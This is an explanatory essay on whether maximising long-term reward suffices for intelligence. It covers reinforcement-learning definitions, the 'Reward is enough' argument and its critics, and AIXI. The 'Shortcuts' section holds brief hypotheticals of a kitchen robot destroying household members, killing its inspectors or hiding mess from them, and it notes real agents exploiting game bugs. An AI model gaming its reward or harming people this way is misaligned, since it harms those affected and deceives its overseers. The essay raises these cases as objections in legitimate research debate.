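# Whether maximising long-term cumulative reward suffices for intelligent behaviour

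## What does it mean to maximise long-term reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a decision-maker can learn to act well from a numerical score. The decision-maker acts, receives a number, and over many trials changes its behaviour to increase the total, without being shown the right action. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and chess better than people do, robot arms that learn to grip objects, and chatbots that follow instructions.

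Maximising long-term reward usually means maximising the total reward an agent receives over a long future. This changes which actions are good, because the largest total often requires the agent to pass up reward now. Some researchers argue that, in a rich enough world, this objective alone is enough to produce planning, learning and general intelligence. The argument depends heavily on its definitions, because "enough" can mean several things and the total can be calculated in several ways.

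### Agent, environment and reward

The agent is the decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $O_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a new observation $O_{t+1}$ and a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, treat the agent as only the decision-making part of an animal or robot, so its body belongs to the environment. The reward normally comes from the environment too, since an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, however, describes a general agent that computes rewards internally by comparing its state with a goal, though he moves the reward into the environment for the standard mathematical model.

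A designer specifies the task by choosing the rewards. To get a robot out of a maze quickly, an engineer can give it −1 for every step it takes inside. A robot that collects empty cans might get +1 per can. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the game ends. None of these rewards specifies how to do the task.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when the environment is in state $s$. Often the agent cannot see the whole state, just as a driver at a bend sees only part of the road. The policy must then depend on the history of observations and actions so far.

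Most of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, which one function describes completely:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

This is the probability that, after action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ and returns reward $r$. It depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. This assumption, called the Markov property, mainly restricts what goes into the state rather than how the world behaves. For example, predicting where a ball in flight will land requires its velocity as well as its position, so the state must include both. As Murphy notes, one can always obtain the Markov property by including the whole past in the state, though such states soon become unwieldy.

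For example, suppose the can-collecting robot's state is just its battery charge, which is either high or low. At high charge, it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. At low charge, it can also recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, the robot has to be rescued and loses 3 points. Recharging earns nothing, but it may still be the best action at low charge because it lets the robot return to searching with a high charge.

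### Return and value

To compare futures, the agent needs to turn a stream of rewards into one number. That number is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The return is the plain sum of the rewards if $\gamma = 1$ and just the next reward if $\gamma = 0$, in which case the agent is myopic.

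Chance usually plays a part in what follows an action, so the agent can only aim at the return on average. The value of a state under a policy is that average:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy when $\gamma$ is below 1.

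Reward and value are easy to confuse. A reward measures one moment, while a value covers everything from that moment on. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties them together for an optimal policy:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

According to the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the best available combination of the next reward and the value of the state the action leads to. An agent that already had the optimal values could act perfectly over its whole future by looking one step ahead and picking the action with the highest total, because the values already include long-term reward. The difficulty is in finding those values. For backgammon, the Bellman equation is a system of about $10^{20}$ equations, one for each state of the game.

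### Four ways to add up reward

Silver and colleagues count the choice of sum as part of the problem. The same environment with the same rewards poses a different problem once the rewards add up differently. Four versions are common:

- Finite sum, $R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T$: the total up to a last step $T$, such as the end of a game.
- Undiscounted endless sum, $\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} R_k$: the plain total with no last step, which may be infinite.
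- Discounted sum, $\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} R_k$ with $\gamma < 1$: a total that stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded.
- Average per step, $\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{T} R_k\bigr]$: the long-run rate at which reward comes in.

Whether an agent waits for a larger reward depends on how it totals reward over time. Consider an agent that can have either 1 point now or 10 points after 20 steps, with no other reward available. A myopic agent compares 1 with 0 and takes the 1 point. An agent that sums undiscounted reward over more than 20 steps compares 1 with 10 and waits, but if its horizon ends before the 10 points arrive, it takes the 1 point. If the agent discounts future reward, its choice depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. An agent that maximises average reward per step over an endless future has no preference, because a single reward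 of either size averages to zero over infinitely many steps.

Each of these agents does the best thing by its own measure, so "maximises reward" is an incomplete description of an agent unless we also specify which sum of rewards it maximises.

A far-sighted agent gives up immediate reward only when doing so increases the total, so a long horizon does not always make an agent patient. If the agent in the example could instead take 1 point on every step, it would collect 21 points over 21 steps, compared with 10 for waiting. The far-sighted agent and the myopic agent would then behave identically, both taking the point on each step.

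### Where greedy choice fails

In his course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Hutter contrasts weather with chess to explain when looking ahead helps.

Each morning someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses. Hutter assigns a loss, which is a reward with the sign reversed, to each outcome. The umbrella's loss is 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses' loss is 0 in the sun and 1.0 in the rain. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1 + 0.2p$ with the umbrella and $p$ with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when $p$ is above 12.5 per cent. The choice doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, so minimising each day's expected loss separately also minimises the expected total over a lifetime. Greedy choice, which considers only the immediate result, is therefore optimal here.

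Chess is different because each move changes which positions can come up later. Under the natural reward nearly every move earns 0, so a player who counted only the next reward would have no reason to prefer one move to another until checkmate was one move away. If captured pieces also earned points, this greedy player would take a queen left as bait and would never give up its own queen to force mate. The player needs to estimate how each move affects the eventual result. Hutter concludes that the agent has to be farsighted, and that the optimal solution is to maximise the expected sum of future reward, the value defined above.

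Maximising long-term reward requires foresight only in an environment where actions have lasting effects. In the umbrella world, an agent that maximises reward over a century needs only a good weather forecast. So if maximising reward requires intelligence, that must be in large part because of the environment.

Both cases also assume that the agent knows how its environment works. Hutter points out that the problem changes drastically if it does not. The agent must then use some of its actions to find out what its actions do, and this may reduce its reward.

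### From reward to intelligence

These definitions don't mention intelligence, but writers usually link them to it through a definition by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes other things that help achieve goals, such as physical strength or wealth.

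McCarthy did not think this settled the question. The next question in his question-and-answer article is whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to human intelligence. He answers "Not yet", because we cannot say in general which computational procedures we want to call intelligent. He also complains that chess programs reached grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding. Someone who agrees can accept that a program achieves its goal and still doubt that this took much intelligence.

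Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in 1992 that it is in a sense "the whole AI problem in a microcosm" (quoted in the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards*, 2022). In 2004 he proposed what researchers now call the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar signal, the reward, that the agent receives.

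Most of the words in that formula rule something out. "Scalar" means one number, so if a car should be both safe and fast, there has to be some exchange rate between safety and speed. "Expected" means that only the average of a gamble counts, so an even chance of 10 points or nothing is as good as a certain 5. "Cumulative" means that rewards at different times are added together. "Well thought of" is the vaguest phrase, and whether the hypothesis is true depends on how one makes it precise.

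Although the hypothesis began as an informal remark, Abel and Ho (2026) still start from it in *The syntax and semantics of goals* when they describe what a goal is in reinforcement learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine McCarthy's definition with Sutton's hypothesis. If intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, and achieving a goal is maximising a sum of rewards, then intelligence is the computational part of maximising a sum of rewards, and solving reinforcement learning would mean building artificial intelligence. They add that the converse may also hold: a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise expected cumulative reward, at least implicitly.

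The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than it may appear. McCarthy's definition refers to goals in the plural, so the two premises together support the view that a system is intelligent if it can maximise whatever reward people set for it, anywhere in the world. They give no reason to think that maximising one particular reward, even perfectly as the umbrella carrier does, makes a system intelligent. Deriving general intelligence from a single reward requires a further premise about how demanding the environment is. Silver and colleagues add one with their reward-is-enough hypothesis, that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward in a complex world.

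### Three senses of "suffices"

The statement that maximising reward suffices for intelligence can therefore stand for three different claims.

Sutton's goal claim is that people can write any goal as a sum of rewards. This is a claim about representation, and it is true if, for every ranking of outcomes that counts as a goal, some reward function has a sum that ranks them in the same order. Mathematical proof is the right way to test this, and a successful robot is hardly evidence for or against it. One genuine goal that no reward function can express would refute the claim in its universal form.

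According to the behaviour claim, the behaviour that best maximises such a sum is intelligent. Silver and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with the goal claim. Even if no reward function can express some goals, the best policy for a reward that people *can* write down might be brilliant. The behaviour claim is about optimal policies, which exist mathematically whether or not anyone can find them. Theorems can show what an optimal policy must do in a given class of environments, but whether the claim holds also depends on what real environments are like and on what we agree to call intelligent. The can-collecting robot has two actions at high charge and three at low, which gives it six policies that do not involve chance, and the best of these is not clever.

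The learning claim is that an agent can learn the best behaviour, or something close to it, from reward. Whether it can depends on algorithms, data and computing time, and most of the evidence has to come from training real systems. Silver and colleagues offer this claim as a conjecture. They expect powerful learning agents in complex environments to develop sophisticated intelligence in practice, but they do not guarantee how much experience that would take, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

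Chess shows how the three claims differ. Writing the goal as a reward takes one line. An optimal policy exists, but it would only play perfect chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play openings and endgames and to keep its king safe from a reward for the result of the game. Nobody has yet computed the optimal policy that it approximates.

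## How is intelligence supposed to follow from reward?

Researchers have usually studied the abilities that make up intelligence one at a time, each with its own objective. A vision program has to label pictures correctly, a language program has to parse sentences, and game theorists look for strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues propose that one objective could take the place of all these. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

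1. In a rich environment, an agent needs many different abilities to collect as much reward as possible.
2. Any behaviour that maximises reward there must therefore show those abilities.
3. Many different rewards would have this effect, so nobody has to find a special one.
4. So the single objective of maximising reward can produce most, and perhaps all, of the abilities we associate with intelligence.

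"Reward is enough" supports the premises with examples rather than proofs. One example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To stay fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them among loose leaves and in the wind, choose where to bury them, and remember the places. It also benefits from misleading other squirrels that might steal its stores. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all help it maximise this one reward. A squirrel that considered only immediate reward would eat every nut straight away, because burying one means giving up a meal now.

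A kitchen robot is rewarded for cleanliness, which a person judges by inspecting the kitchen now and then. To earn that reward, the robot has to recognise utensils despite clutter, glare and burnt-on food. Less obviously, language and social skill could help it. It could learn from conversation that a mess is coming, and it would have less to clean if it persuaded small children to make less mess.

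The third example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it only needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it could learn how tides move them, persuade people to help, quarry rock and shape new pebbles, invent machinery, and eventually build a corporation. Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may therefore matter little. According to course slides from McGill University, this "may be true for many simple reward signals in many environments".

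The pebble example works only if the sum of rewards gives enough weight to the far future. An agent building a corporation gives up pebbles it could have picked up in the meantime, so it would build one only if it counted distant reward.

A single objective might also explain why an ability exists and how it fits with other abilities. An animal classifies crocodiles to avoid being bitten, so how dangerous it is to mistake one for a log depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. A program that maximises labelling accuracy treats the mistake the same way in both situations.

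### The conjecture about learning

The argument so far concerns only the best possible behaviour. Silver and colleagues make a separate conjecture about learning. They reason that an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward must eventually acquire any ability that repeatedly increases it. They also think a long-lived agent has little alternative to learning. A person might grow up in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, go blind, or live through a war, and no brain can hold the knowledge for all of these lives in advance.

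"Eventually" could mean a very long time, since the conjecture does not guarantee sample efficiency (learning from little experience) and a reward of one number per step gives little information. Silver and colleagues answer that the agent can also learn from its observations, by predicting what comes next or by watching other agents. The agent also does not have to start from nothing. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, and in that case evolution supplies the knowledge.

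A single reward may also work poorly for teaching several things at once. The online essay *Reward Is Not Enough* considers how to design the brain of a bird that learns to sing by practice. The obvious reward rises with the quality of the song, but it also affects how the bird divides its time between practising and foraging. A reward for surviving and breeding would balance the two correctly, but it would arrive far too rarely to teach the bird individual notes.

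Even successful training might not produce an agent that aims at reward. The Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes an AI whose training has reinforced its thoughts about trash. This AI could press a button that would reinforce it directly, but it may have no motive to do so, since its training never reinforced thoughts about reinforcement. The conjecture is compatible with this, because it concerns the abilities that training produces. However, "reward maximiser" may then describe the training better than it describes the trained agent.

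### Language and general intelligence

Language is a hard case for the argument because by 2021 researchers had made great progress on it with a different objective, predicting the text in a large corpus. Silver and colleagues doubt that this objective alone can produce the full ability to use language. People speak to change what others do. A salesperson, for example, learns the words that sell, and a politician the words that win votes. What people need to talk about also depends on their situation. A miner needs to discuss whether the rock is stable and a farmer whether the soil is fertile, and both lose working time by talking. No corpus contains the right words for every new problem, such as a rival's new grievance.

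An agent that maximises reward has a reason to learn language. If it understands a shout of "danger", it can avoid a loss, and if it can say "fetch" to a dog, it can get an object without walking. Where food depends on other people, it may have to follow complicated directions, negotiate, and build relationships that make later negotiations easier. On this account, language is one more way of acting on an environment that contains listeners.

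Researchers often define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many contexts, and test it with a large set of environments, so it is not obvious how one reward in one environment could produce it. Silver and colleagues answer that a sufficiently varied life already contains those many goals. An animal that seeks only food and offspring must forage, fight and flee, and adapt to injury or drought. An artificial agent that maximised only its battery life might face just as many subgoals.

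This supplies the premise needed to reconcile McCarthy's definition, which refers to "goals" in the plural, with Sutton's single reward. The agent pursues many goals as subgoals, but only those that serve its own reward. A superb pebble collector might be able to write a sonnet, for instance to persuade a quarry owner, but it would have no reason to write one for anybody who could not help it get pebbles.

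### Why not prediction, imitation or evolution?

Silver and colleagues argue that the main alternatives to reward maximisation are not enough for intelligence on their own. Reward could still be enough even if one of these alternatives were too.

Prediction alone does not tell an agent how to act. In Hutter's weather example, even a perfect forecast of rain does not settle whether to carry an umbrella until someone assigns a loss to each choice. Chen (2026) reaches a similar view in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which compares six definitions of intelligence, including reward optimisation. Chen favours definitions based on prediction but finds that they fail to explain how predictions lead to benefits. Chen therefore proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

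An agent can learn to act by imitating human data, but this may limit it to what people already do. Silver and colleagues argue by analogy that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that tries things out can discover behaviour that nobody has recorded.

Evolution is closer to the view in *Reward is Enough*, which treats reproductive success as one possible reward. The paper adds that artificial agents can have other goals and can use methods other than mutation. Natural selection might also explain a baby's brain better than an adult's, which owes much to learning within one lifetime. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, disputes that evolution maximises a reward at all. Suppose a mutation makes an animal more fertile but less tolerant of heat. Its descendants may multiply for many generations until a heatwave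 kills them all. A reward of +1 per child would have scored the mutation as a success, but a correct score would depend on the fitness of every later descendant. If Alexander is right, human evolution is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it first appears.

The last rival is the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to minimise surprise. Silver and colleagues object that nobody can direct such an agent towards an arbitrary goal, so it may lack abilities that the goal would require, such as the tactics to checkmate an opponent. A defender could make the agent expect to win, so that losing would surprise it, but that expectation would then function as a reward.

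The case against prediction is weaker than it was in 2021. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reviews tests of language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. In one set of tests of understanding other minds, GPT-4 models matched or exceeded people on most tasks, although other researchers found that performance fell when they reworded such problems. Silver and colleagues listed social understanding among the abilities that reward could produce. Apparently an agent can acquire at least some of it another way, which is evidence against reward being necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

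### How much of the work does the environment do?

The first premise is about rich environments and fails in simple ones. Lecture slides from Hacettepe University describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner earns one point per clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. It can see which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Three rules are enough to maximise its score: clean the square if it is dirty, otherwise move right from the left square and left from the right one.

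No agent can score higher than this machine. If both squares start dirty, any agent needs at least three actions to clean, move and clean again. With points counted after each action, the highest possible total is 1 + 1 + 998 × 2 = 1,998, which the machine reaches. It then moves back and forth between clean squares for the remaining steps. It maximises long-term reward without memory, learning or planning.

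An even simpler case is an environment that returns the same reward whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, including doing nothing.

The behaviour claim does not hold in every environment, and Silver and colleagues make it only for rich ones. They therefore need a definition of "rich" that does not assume the conclusion. If a rich environment is just one where high reward requires intelligence, the first premise is true by definition. They offer a better criterion for learning. In their hardest environments, the knowledge an agent might need far exceeds what it can store, so the agent has to learn. This criterion is a property of the environment and the agent's capacity. They offer no comparable criterion for language or social intelligence beyond the presence of other agents.

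Even in nature, if reproduction is the reward, intelligence is not the only way to do well. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Silver and colleagues could reply that the body counts as part of the environment, and that a plant's body offers few actions to choose from. This is a good reply, but it means that an environment's richness depends on what the agent can sense and do as well as on its surroundings, so a squirrel and an oak in the same wood face very different problems.

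Glukhov also describes economic models in which traders with "zero intelligence" produce believable market behaviour, apparently because of the market's rules rather than the traders. These models show that complicated behaviour is poor evidence of a complicated mind, but they do not refute the second premise, because they do not show that a simple trader earns as much as a clever one could. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) leaves to future work the related question of whether reward can induce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

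### Shortcuts

The second premise is that a maximiser must show the abilities in question. Glukhov denies this for the kitchen robot, because it could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer has to give the robot rules about what it must not do, and the intelligence in those rules comes from the designer.

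This is a serious objection to building such a robot, but a weaker one to the claim about intelligence, because overpowering a household would itself take perception, planning and some understanding of people. And if the reward comes from human inspection, a robot that killed the inspectors would receive no more of it, though it might still learn to hide the mess. Glukhov does refute the step from "cleanliness" to the particular abilities on the list, since nothing guarantees that the best policy involves talking to children.

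Alexander gives milder cases, such as game-playing agents that learned to exploit bugs in video games and image classifiers that learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours. In each case the learner scored well without the ability its designers had in mind. A reward produces an ability only if the agent has no easier way to earn as much, and in a complex environment it is hard to rule one out in advance.

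### Is the hypothesis empty?

Every behaviour is optimal for some reward. For any policy, we can define a reward that gives the agent 1 point whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. If the policy is to bang its head against a wall, an agent that does so maximises its reward. So if "intelligence serves reward maximisation" means only that some reward fits intelligent behaviour, the same is true of every other behaviour.

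Silver and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that their hypothesis is much stronger. They claim that abilities arise from simple rewards that serve some practical purpose, without anyone designing the reward to produce those abilities. The pebble reward, for example, is not defined in terms of tides, language or companies. On this reading the hypothesis could be wrong, and it would be hard to defend if agents could collect nearly all the available reward in rich environments without memory or planning.

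The data scientist Herbert Roitblat makes a related objection in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, that the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares this to Molière's bachelor, who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

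Sutton comes close to conceding part of this. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), he says that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". So reward is linked to the word "intelligence" largely by definition, but not to memory, language or planning, which no definition of reward mentions. Roitblat's complaint is fair where Silver and colleagues slide from the first link to the second.

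### What the designer supplies

Roitblat's more interesting objection is that learning programs owe much of their success to assumptions their designers built in. He recalls a neural network from 1986 that learned the past tense of English verbs, apparently by a general learning rule. Lachter and Bever later showed that the way the network represented the sounds of words already contained the information it needed.

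Roitblat finds that AlphaZero also relied on its human designers. DeepMind gave the program the rules, a tree of possible moves, a method for searching the tree, and a network that assigns a probability to each move in a given position. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that Go stones cannot be stacked. "Rewards select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives," Roitblat writes. He argues that a general intelligence would have to invent its own representations, which human designers have so far supplied.

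The education researcher Stephen Downes answers that he has seen many arguments of this form, and that neural networks have always eventually done what the critics said they could not. His answer relies on past successes and doesn't rebut the argument itself. A more direct answer is that only the elementary actions have to exist beforehand. An agent that can type letters can in principle type any book, including one nobody has thought of, and reward can select new sequences as well as old actions. But there are far too many sequences to try, so the agent needs good representations to find the right ones in a reasonable time.

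Roitblat's objection therefore applies to the learning claim and hardly at all to the behaviour claim. Sutton makes the same distinction in the AIhub interview: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

### Behaviourism and economic man

Glukhov thinks the hypothesis repeats two earlier attempts to explain behaviour by a single principle. One is behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Its best-known advocate, B. F. Skinner, extended it from rats and pigeons to language, and Noam Chomsky's 1959 review became the standard criticism. In Roitblat's retelling, if someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would attribute the response to some feature of the painting and a past reward for that response. The person might equally have said "hideous" or "let's get some lunch", and Skinner could propose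 a hidden reward for each.

Silver and colleagues reply that, unlike behaviourism, reinforcement learning lets the agent build and use an internal state. Sutton also says in his interview that reinforcement learning studies what happens inside the mind. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states but gave them a secondary role. He may be right about the history, but according to the account he quotes, behaviourism declined because it tried to explain behaviour without reference to inner mental activity. A theory about which objective an agent serves can be compatible with all of that activity. Chomsky's complaint still applies whenever someone explains behaviour by a reward that nobody has identified independently.

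The other source of the idea is *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economic models who always maximises wealth. Real people often do not maximise wealth. Glukhov argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and that the typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime by honest work. Glukhov adds that literature, art and philosophy can leave their makers much worse off.

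This is evidence against the view that people maximise income. It is little guide to what a maximiser would do, so an artificial agent could still become intelligent by maximising reward even if people never did. Defenders could also say that the innovator's reward includes a sense of calling. But each such addition brings the theory closer to the empty version, in which some reward fits whatever people do. Defenders have a better answer for literature, which is that people may have acquired language because it helped them get food and allies, and then used it for things that bring no reward. Reward would still explain how people acquired the ability, though not many of the ways they use it.

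Glukhov's remaining objection is that real goals conflict. Researchers disagree about whether one number can represent such goals, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues for using several numbers.

### Can reinforcement learning design itself?

Alexander tests the hypothesis on an ability that Silver and colleagues leave out: designing reinforcement-learning agents. People can do this to some degree, so a general intelligence should be able to. If people can design good agents and reward can lead an agent to do so too, that is strong evidence for the hypothesis. If people can design them but reward cannot lead an agent to do so, reward is not enough. If people cannot design good enough agents, reward is not a practical route to general intelligence for us, whether or not it could lead an agent to design them.

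He then constructs an environment that would reward the ability directly. On each round, it picks a random number $k$, and the agent must write, in $k$ keystrokes, a program for a new agent and a proof that the program is an agent. A function $f$ measures how good the new agent is, and the parent agent receives that measurement as its reward, or −1 for an invalid entry. Fixing the length stops the parent from repeatedly submitting the same short, mediocre design for quick reward. The proof keeps out programs that would run forever and stall the environment.

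Most of the difficulty is now in $f$, which has to measure how good an agent is in general. The best-known candidate, by Shane Legg and Hutter, cannot be computed exactly, though a computable approximation exists. Alexander suggests running existing agents in such an environment to see whether they produce good offspring, but he doubts they would produce agents better than themselves.

If $f$ is accurate, the behaviour claim passes this test almost by construction, because the optimal policy submits the best design that fits, so only the learning claim is at risk. Demanding a special reward for agent design is also odd, because the hypothesis is that abilities arise without special rewards. The pebble collector already has a reason to build machines that learn to collect pebbles. Alexander anticipates this and replies that we could not be sure it would need to build them, since it might find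 a way to do without them. This is the same problem of shortcuts, which affects every ability on the list equally.

His other argument is harder to answer. Suppose someone shows that reward can produce an agent that learns chess. People can design such agents, so reward should also produce an agent that designs chess learners, then one that designs designers of chess learners, and so on. Nobody can confirm a claim about all abilities by checking them one at a time. The claim needs a general argument, and Silver and colleagues support the first premise of theirs with examples.

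### Where do the goals come from?

In all these examples, someone other than the agent sets the reward, whereas people seem to choose many of their own goals. Several recent authors think the hypothesis leaves this out. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports reward-is-enough but holds that an agent must set its own goals and values and rebuild them when necessary. It argues that current reinforcement learning appears to lack this ability.

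Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that external rewards teach an agent what its present tasks require and leave it unprepared for others. In the game Minecraft, an agent that maximises control over its surroundings might build a wooden fortress that suits the forest and is no use in the desert. An agent that looked after its knowledge of materials and building techniques could start again anywhere. They propose to reward an agent for being able to change its own store of knowledge $Z$ in many ways and with predictable results. If $\omega$ is a sequence of edits and $Z'$ the resulting store, the quantity to maximise is

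$$I(Z';\omega \mid Z) = H(Z' \mid Z) - H(Z' \mid Z, \omega)$$

The first term on the right measures the variety of stores the agent could reach, and the second subtracts its uncertainty about what a given edit will do. Zhou and colleagues have changed what the reward measures, but the agent still maximises a number, which they themselves call an intrinsic reward.

Gershman (2025) goes further in *Subjective functions* and suggests that human-like intelligence may lie partly in the ability to invent objectives. He cites an experiment with four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils on the wall, some within easy reach and others higher up. When an adult told the children to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one. When the adult invited them to make a game of it, they tended to jump for the high ones, choosing a harder goal and then pursuing it sensibly.

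In Gershman's model, an agent picks a goal $g$ and receives reward $R_g$ for reaching it. It keeps an estimate $\hat V_g$ of the value of each state, and its prediction error at each step is the amount by which things turn out better than it expected:

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

The agent chooses goals by the expected discounted sum of these errors. With the estimate held fixed, neighbouring terms cancel, and the sum is $V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$, the true value minus the estimated one. Goals that the agent already knows how to reach, or correctly believes to be hopeless, score zero. It therefore favours goals at which it can do better than it expects. An ordinary maximiser that found reward at the end of a maze would stay there collecting it, while Gershman's agent would look for another maze once it knew how to reach the reward.

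Gershman also provides the best reply to the objection. He notes that any agent of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary agent in a single Markov decision process by including its current goal and estimates in the state. Choosing a goal is then one more action, and the sum of prediction errors is the return. So self-chosen goals are compatible with reward maximisation in principle. Gershman claims that the two-level version has a practical advantage, because once the agent has settled on a goal, it can look for a good policy in a much smaller space of states.

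Bakshi makes the broadest objection of this kind. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including curiosity, forming one's own goals, and a time horizon of decades, and argues that none reduces to any other. He concludes that no single advance in architecture can produce general intelligence. However, Silver and colleagues propose a single objective rather than a single architecture, and one process can produce many things that need separate explanations. A squirrel's memory does not reduce to its eyesight, though both help it get food. Bakshi also fully analyses only six of the constraints. Curiosity, goal formation and time horizon are among the other seventeen, which he calls candidates.

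## Would a perfect reward maximiser be intelligent?

Silver and colleagues argue from imagined examples of a squirrel, a robot and a pebble collector, and it is hard to prove much about these. Hutter had proposed a more exact test case in 2000, an agent called AIXI that maximises expected reward perfectly without knowing in advance which environment it is in. No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, so nobody can build it, but researchers can prove what it would do because it is defined mathematically. Using AIXI also removes the need to define a rich environment, because AIXI has to cope with every environment that a program could simulate.

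Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, since a program could search every line of play, but would not make artificial intelligence trivial. It would not produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the computer should solve. He offers AIXI as a statement of that problem.

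### How AIXI works

AIXI starts with a list of every computable environment, including those that involve chance. It gives each environment $\nu$ a starting weight of

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more. The starting weights together are AIXI's prior. They depend on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

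As the agent acts, it builds up a history $h$ of actions, observations and rewards, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w_\nu(h) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h)}{\sum_\rho w_\rho\,\rho(h)}$$

Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ would have returned these observations and rewards in response to these actions. Environments in which what happened had zero probability drop to zero weight, and those in which it was highly probable gain weight.

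Finally, AIXI works out the value $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ of every policy $\pi$ in every environment, averages over environments using the current weights, and takes the next action of the policy with the highest average:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

It repeats all this at every step. The designer still has to choose a lifetime or a discount.

A cut-down version with two environments shows how the steps combine. Suppose an agent can pull lever A, which always pays 0.5, or lever B. In one environment, which has a 10-bit program, B always pays 0. In the other, which has a 12-bit program, B always pays 1. The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent gives B a probability of 0.2 of paying. A myopic agent compares 0.2 with 0.5 and pulls A forever. An agent that sums reward over $T$ steps also considers a more complicated policy: pull B once, stay with it if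 it pays, and otherwise go back to A. The expected return of that policy is

$$0.2\,T + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(T-1) = 0.6\,T - 0.4$$

Never trying B is worth $0.5\,T$, so trying it is better whenever $T$ is more than 4.

The formula contains no instruction to explore. The agent tries B because the information raises its expected return, and it stops experimenting after one pull because it has nothing left to learn. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that this differs from giving an agent a bonus for novelty, since AIXI seeks only information it expects to be useful.

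Planning comes from the same maximisation. To evaluate a policy, AIXI has to work out what it would do after each possible observation, what might follow, and what it would do then. The full formula alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over what the environment might return, until the end of the agent's lifetime.

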